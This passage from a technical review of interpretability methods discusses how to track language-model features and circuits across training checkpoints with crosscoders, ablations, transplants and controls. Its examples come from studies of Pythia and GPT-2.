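A crosscoder avoids tracking heads altogether. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of several checkpoints at once, using a shared list of features. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as "this is a plural noun". If *c* is a checkpoint and *x* a token in its context, the reconstruction is

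$$\hat{h}_c(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_{i,c} + b_c.$$

Feature *i* has the same activity $f_i(x)$ at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction $d_{i,c}$ for that feature. (The constant $b_c$ is the same for all tokens.) The length of $d_{i,c}$ indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *c*, and the angle between two checkpoints' directions shows how far the feature's direction has rotated between them. The feature keeps the index *i* even if a different head produces it at a later checkpoint.

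Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, mainly using a middle layer. Each feature has a direction at each checkpoint, and they checked the lengths of these directions by training linear probes to detect the features. Probes generally had lower error at checkpoints where the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. Some features grew gradually and others appeared abruptly.

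For most features, the directions before and after about step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, as in the worst case of the transplant example. But most of these features only began to form around step 1,000 and were very weak before then, so their early directions may be little more than noise. The slower rotation that Ge and colleagues found afterwards is better evidence that working features change direction. Directions at the end of training still resembled those from just after step 1,000, which makes transplants within that later period more promising.

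The feature that contributes most to a behavior can also change during training. In Pythia 160M, three features alternated as the main contributor to the correct verb on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt performance throughout training, but ablating any one of them across checkpoints would have been misleading about the set as a whole.

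A feature can be present without affecting the answer. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. They compared three checkpoints at a time and calculated each one's share of the feature's total effect. In Pythia 1B, they tested how the model chose the right verb form after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, while one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, so the features the model relied on kept changing long after that.

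Bayazit and colleagues calculated these shares from the size of each effect and ignored its sign, so the shares can hide a reversal at a transition. A feature that lowered the logit difference by 1 before the transition and raised it by 1 afterwards would get equal shares for the two checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin found this kind of reversal at the second "John", so the signed effects need reporting as well. The effects are also estimated from gradients, so directly ablating the most important features would be a useful check.

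### Features that only seem new

A crosscoder can also miss a weak early version of a feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. In the standard version, the penalty grows with the length of each direction.

Suppose a feature has true strength *s* at some checkpoint, its activity is 1, and the crosscoder gives it a direction of length *w*. If the penalty has weight λ, the crosscoder minimises

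$$(s-w)^2 + \lambda w,$$

which gives *w* = *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature that grows steadily from 0 to 1 has zero length until its strength passes 0.2. It then seems to appear from nothing, although it has been growing all along. For research on abrupt transitions, this is a serious error, because it makes gradual growth look like a sudden start.

The crosscoder may also represent one concept with different features at different checkpoints, which would make it look as if a new feature had replaced an old one. Minder and colleagues found both problems when they compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version. Many features that seemed to exist only in the chat model were also present in the base model. Training the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch, largely avoided these errors.

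Their evidence comes from chat-tuning, but the same penalty could cause the same errors across pretraining checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues describe a loss with this kind of penalty, and Ge and colleagues used a modified one that also depends on the length of each direction.

Minder and colleagues also developed a check called latent scaling. Adapted to two checkpoints, it takes a feature that seems to exist only at the later one and finds the multiple β of its late direction that best explains the early activations:

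$$\beta_{\text{early}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\| \beta f(x)\, d_{\text{late}} - h_{\text{early}}(x) \right\|^2$$

If β is about as large for the early activations as for the late ones, the feature was already present. But this check assumes that the feature's direction hasn't changed. If it has rotated by 90 degrees, β can be zero even when the early feature is strong. Across pretraining checkpoints, a value near one is therefore good evidence of an early feature, but a value near zero is only weak evidence against one.

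Crosscoders also have practical limits. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training one on two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours on one high-end GPU, and that training one on three takes 12 hours. They also found that early checkpoints produce features that are harder to interpret, and that comparing very different checkpoints leaves more of the features unused.

A crosscoder for one layer can also give quite different dates from an analysis of heads. In Pythia 6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, whereas Yin and Steinhardt dated induction heads to around step 1,000 in every Pythia model they followed. The two studies defined induction differently, so both dates could be right, but one can't substitute for the other.

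### Testing three versions of the circuit

No single remedy handles every kind of drift. A researcher with checkpoints from before and after a transition can combine three tests, scoring each by logit difference:

1. **Fixed circuit.** Find the circuit at the late checkpoint. At the early checkpoint, ablate the same components, then run the keep-only test on them. Compare both results with those for random components from the same layers.
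2. **Rediscovered circuit.** Search the early checkpoint several times, using new prompts from the same templates. Keep the connections that most searches select, and test them on prompts that none of the searches used. Then try the early and late circuits in each other's networks.
3. **Aligned transplant.** Run both checkpoints on the same ordinary text and find the rotation that best maps the early residual stream onto the late one. Apply this rotation to the output of the early components, and insert the result into the late network in place of the late circuit's output. Include a same-input control.

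The alignment in the third test needs care, because a flexible map could supply the ability under investigation. If *R* is the rotation, the researcher chooses it to minimise

$$\sum_x \left\| R\,h_{\text{early}}(x) - h_{\text{late}}(x) \right\|^2.$$

A rotation preserves length, so a component that writes with strength 0.2 keeps that strength after alignment. A map that could also stretch vectors might turn 0.2 into 1 and make a weak component look fully developed. Fitting the rotation on text unrelated to the task also makes it harder for the rotation to encode the answer.

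One rotation may not be enough, since different features can rotate by different amounts. Testing the alignment first on a component that passes the same ablation test at both checkpoints, such as an established previous-token head, is therefore useful. If that transplant fails, a failed transplant of the candidate mechanism is little evidence against that mechanism. A crosscoder is an alternative, because its paired directions let a researcher translate one feature at a time.

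The three tests will often disagree, and the pattern of disagreement is informative:

| Fixed circuit at the early checkpoint | Rediscovered circuit | Aligned transplant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an effect | Mostly the same components | Works | The mechanism had already begun to form |
| No effect | Works, with other components | Works | The job moved to new components |
| Has an effect | Mostly the same components | Fails | The components changed their job |
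| No effect | Works, with other components | Fails | A different mechanism came first |
| No effect | None found | Works | The parts existed but something else was missing |
| No effect | None found | Fails | The mechanism was probably absent |

Repeating the transplant without the rotation shows whether the directions have changed. If the transplant works only with the rotation, the early components did the same job using different directions.

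When the transplant fails but the early components clearly matter, prompts that separate the components' possible roles can help show whether those roles have changed. For a head that may have changed from induction to function vectors, a researcher could ablate it at both checkpoints on repeated random strings and then on tasks with examples. If ablation hurts performance only on the random strings at the early checkpoint and only on the tasks with examples at the late one, the head has changed roles. If the damage is the same at both checkpoints, the transplant more likely failed because of a faulty alignment.

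The last two rows of the table depend most on the transplant. Just before a transition, the search may find no circuit only because the model's logit difference is too small. If the alignment also fails on the component that is known to work, the remaining tests can't show whether the mechanism is absent or its parts are ready but not yet connected.

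## Redundant parts, replacement values and missing controls

An ablation can mislead even if no component drifts. When a researcher removes a head, the rest of the network may still be able to perform its function. The measured effect also depends on the value that replaces the head's output and on which test items count towards the score. All of these factors can change between checkpoints.

### Spare copies

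Singh and colleagues removed the second-layer heads from their finished network one at a time. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about 1%. When they kept that head and removed the other seven, the network still reached 98% accuracy, on a task where guessing between the two labels in the sequence gives 50%. The strongest head can therefore do nearly all of layer 2's work alone, but removing it has little effect because the other seven can do that work between them.

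Layer 1 also had redundant heads. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, but removing them one at a time made only one look important. Keep-only tests showed that any of the three could raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above 50%.

Singh and colleagues ran the single-head tests only on the finished network. Their attention measurements show that the strongest head formed first and others followed. Just after the jump in accuracy, there were probably few other heads that could replace it, so removing it would have lowered accuracy by far more than 1%. If so, ablating it at every checkpoint would show its measured importance peaking around the transition and then fading, even if the head never got weaker. A researcher could easily conclude that the network had stopped using it.

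### Backups that respond to damage

The spare heads in that network were always active, but other backups do little until another component fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured the contributions again.

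In reported examples, ablating one layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. Both changes made the ablated layer look less important than its direct contribution suggested. Researchers call this self-repair, although the weights don't change. The later layers produce different outputs because they receive different inputs.

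The model had trained without dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training and might be expected to produce backups. McGrath and colleagues describe these first examples as largely anecdotal, and they ablated whole layers on one set of factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect when they ablated single heads, on ordinary training text and in several families of model. The compensation was incomplete and varied a lot in size.

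Self-repair is harder to detect than ordinary spare capacity. Suppose a rival mechanism lowers the logit difference by 4 and head X raises it by 6. Later in training, head Y forms and can also add 6. Y may be active all the time or only when X is missing.

| | X only | X and Y both active | Y active only without X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, nothing removed | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Logit difference without X | −4 | 2 | 2 |
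| Accuracy lost by removing X | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference lost by removing X | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Logit difference lost by removing X and Y | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Head X is equally strong in all three cases. If head Y is always active, a graded score still shows what X contributes. If Y becomes active only when X is removed, the graded score doesn't show X's contribution either, and the researcher has to remove both heads.

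GPT-2 small has backups of the second kind for the indirect object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the model's three main name-mover heads changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Removing them together with eight backup heads identified in earlier work does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven heads' separate effects combined.

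### Does redundancy grow during training?

If backups form after a transition, single-head ablations should lose their effect at later checkpoints. The direct evidence for this is thin.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed one name-mover head while a model was fine-tuned on the indirect object task. It estimated self-repair as the head's direct effect minus the drop in logit difference when the head was removed. Self-repair rose roughly linearly and then shifted abruptly. This result covers only one head during fine-tuning, and the paper recommends further study.

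*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, compared ablating heads of interest with ablating baseline heads across Pythia's training. In the last layers of the 410-million-parameter model, the effects of the two ablations were distinguishable only at step 1,000. Growing redundancy could explain this, but the heads of interest could equally have stopped contributing to the task.

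In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) ablated single heads in language models of four sizes, at two checkpoints each, and tested how well the models copied. Shortly after the ability appeared in the smallest model, only a previous-token head and an induction head were individually necessary. At the final checkpoint of the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, no single head was necessary, and accuracy was 95% with or without any one of them. The smallest group of heads whose removal destroyed the ability grew from one or two in the small or early models to three in the large, late ones.

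The pattern agrees with Singh and colleagues' findings on induction heads, but it is suggestive at best. The models compared differ in both age and size, so some of the extra redundancy may come from the larger models having more heads. The 95% figures are accuracies, which could stay high even if the margin between right and wrong answers fell. Dong is a sole independent author, and this part of the work covers one task.

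A companion test in the same paper also needs caution. Across seven tasks, removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random other head left all of it. But Dong counted only the 32 cases in which at least two heads had already proved individually necessary, which partly guaranteed large losses. The control heads were ones that had not proved necessary, which favours small losses. The paper also gives the total as 120 cases, although three model sizes, five checkpoints and seven tasks make 105.

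### What replaces the missing part

Suppose a head adds *b* to the logit of every name and an additional 1 to the logit of the right name. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the right name's logit by *b* + 1. Setting it to its average over many prompts with different right answers lowers that logit by only about 1, because the average still contains *b*. If *b* grows from 0 to 3 during training, the effect of zero ablation rises from 1 to 4 while the effect of mean ablation stays the same, so whether the mechanism appears to have strengthened depends on which ablation the researcher uses.

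Zero ablation measures the general push towards names as well as the choice between them, while mean ablation measures only the choice. Using the logit difference would remove the discrepancy in this example, since *b* raises both names equally, but it can't when later layers respond nonlinearly to *b*.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects by ablating everything outside it, and varied the method. The original researchers had found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below zero. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and the score rose with the number of prompts in the average.

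Mean ablation uses a different replacement value at each checkpoint because a head's average activation changes as the network learns. Reusing one checkpoint's average at another would not solve this, since the same vector may represent something else there. It is better to recompute the average at each checkpoint on the same prompts and compare at least two kinds of replacement. If the head's measured effect grows only under zero ablation, the growth may be in the part of its output that is the same on every prompt.

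### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Activation patching has a related problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared corrupting a component in a clean run with restoring it in a corrupted run. They define the interaction as the gap between the two effects:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{drop from corrupting} - \text{gain from restoring}.$$

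In GPT-2 small, restoring one name-mover head raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting the same head lowered it by only 0.29. The two effects differ because the model's other activations are different in the two runs. A researcher who only corrupted heads would rank this one far too low.

They proved that three things limit the interaction: how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, how much the rest of the network's activity differs, and how strongly the output curves in response. The first two are likely to grow across a transition, as the network learns to tell the prompts apart. As in the earlier two-factor example, corrupting an unchanged component can then do more damage at the later checkpoint simply because the rest of the network has improved.

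Very similar prompts keep the interaction small, but they can hide parts of the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the two kinds of patching ranked heads almost identically. But both prompts still contained a repeated name, so a corrupting patch would have missed the induction heads.

The choice of replacement may affect which heads count as backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took replacement activations from prompts with three different names. With these replacements, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name-movers had about the same effect whether or not the main name-movers were working. Gong and colleagues, who set heads to zero, found that the known backups as a group stood out clearly once the main heads were removed. The two studies also scored the effects differently, so the replacement may not explain all of the disagreement.

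### Test items that come and go

Researchers often test an ablation only on items that the model gets right, because it can't break an answer that is already wrong. But the set of right answers changes during training. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly at an early checkpoint, and ablating a head breaks 10 of those answers. At a later checkpoint the model answers all 100 correctly, and the ablation breaks the same 10 plus 70 of the new ones. The share of right answers lost has risen from 50% to 80%, even though the ablation has the same effect on the original 20 questions.

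Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, had the reverse of this problem with a 30-million-parameter model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. The model had to follow chains of relations in an invented world. Lam-Muir asked whether probes could read an answer from the model's activations before the model gave it, and whether they improved at this during training. Only questions the model had not yet answered correctly counted, so fewer remained as the model improved.

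From one checkpoint to the next, only 54.6% of the eligible questions stayed eligible. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set with at least two questions for each of the 40 possible answers, but found none, even across two neighbouring checkpoints. No question was eligible throughout the stage. A curve would have mixed changes in the model with changes in the questions, so Lam-Muir reported that the design could not measure the trend.

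Only 8.9% of questions per step left because the model had answered them, so most of the turnover seems to have had other causes. The study also used probes, in one small model, but the selection problem comes from the design and would affect an ablation score in the same way.

Scoring an intervention only on questions the model got wrong can also hide damage, because the score leaves out right answers that the intervention makes wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested an intervention on checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. When the answer a probe decoded from the activations differed from the model's answer, the intervention pushed the activations towards the probe's answer. This corrected 2% of the model's wrong answers early in training and 67% late. On all the test questions, however, it lowered accuracy at step 8,000 from 25.5% to 23.8%, so it must have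 made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. At the final step it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

### Controls and what they address

| Control | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Random components, equal in number and from the same layers | Damage that almost any ablation would do |
| Group ablation | Spare copies and backups that make each part look unnecessary |
| Keep-only test | A capable part that looks unimportant because others can replace it |
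| Graded score | Effects too small to change the answer, and spare capacity that keeps accuracy high |
| Several replacement values, and patching in both directions | Changes that come from the baseline or from the rest of the network |
| Fixed item set | Comparing different questions at different checkpoints |
| Several seeds | Accidents of one training run |
| Untrained model | Effects that come from the architecture or the test itself |

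Random components used as a control should at least match the ablated ones in layer and number. Gong and colleagues used stricter matching to test whether the backups were exposed specifically by removing the main name-movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grew after the name-movers or a matched set had been removed. A known backup outranked another head about 94% of the time after removal of the name-movers, but only 40% of the time after removal of the matched sets, which is slightly worse than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of those particular heads and not to damage in general.

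Choosing which heads to ablate together is difficult because there are so many combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid most of that search by starting from a known set and testing every other head twice, once with the set present and once with it removed. This takes 284 evaluations for a set of three. However, the search has to start from a head that already looks important, and a late checkpoint may not have one. In that case, it is reasonable to start from the heads that mattered just after the transition, if they still have the same function.

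Ablating a larger group doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. With the circuit gone, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name. Comparing effect sizes across checkpoints is therefore risky unless the same group is ablated at both.

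A fixed set of questions works best with a graded score such as the logit difference, which can be computed whether or not the model answers correctly. The researcher can then choose the questions before looking at any checkpoint and keep them all. Wang and colleagues, in their study of two-step facts, instead used only questions that the model answered correctly at every checkpoint. This also keeps the set constant, but it excludes the questions the model learned during the transition.

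A researcher who trains several seeds has to choose the heads again in each run, because head 3 in one network has no particular relation to head 3 in another. Singh and colleagues pooled all 40 second-layer heads from five runs and found that those with stronger induction attention also did better alone, so the relationship didn't depend on one unusual head.

An untrained model shows what the architecture and the test produce by themselves, but it is not a complete baseline. In the worded version of Lam-Muir's task, probes found the right answer 5.6% of the time in the trained model and 2.5% in an untrained one. Guessing from answer frequencies alone would have scored 4.8%, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap.
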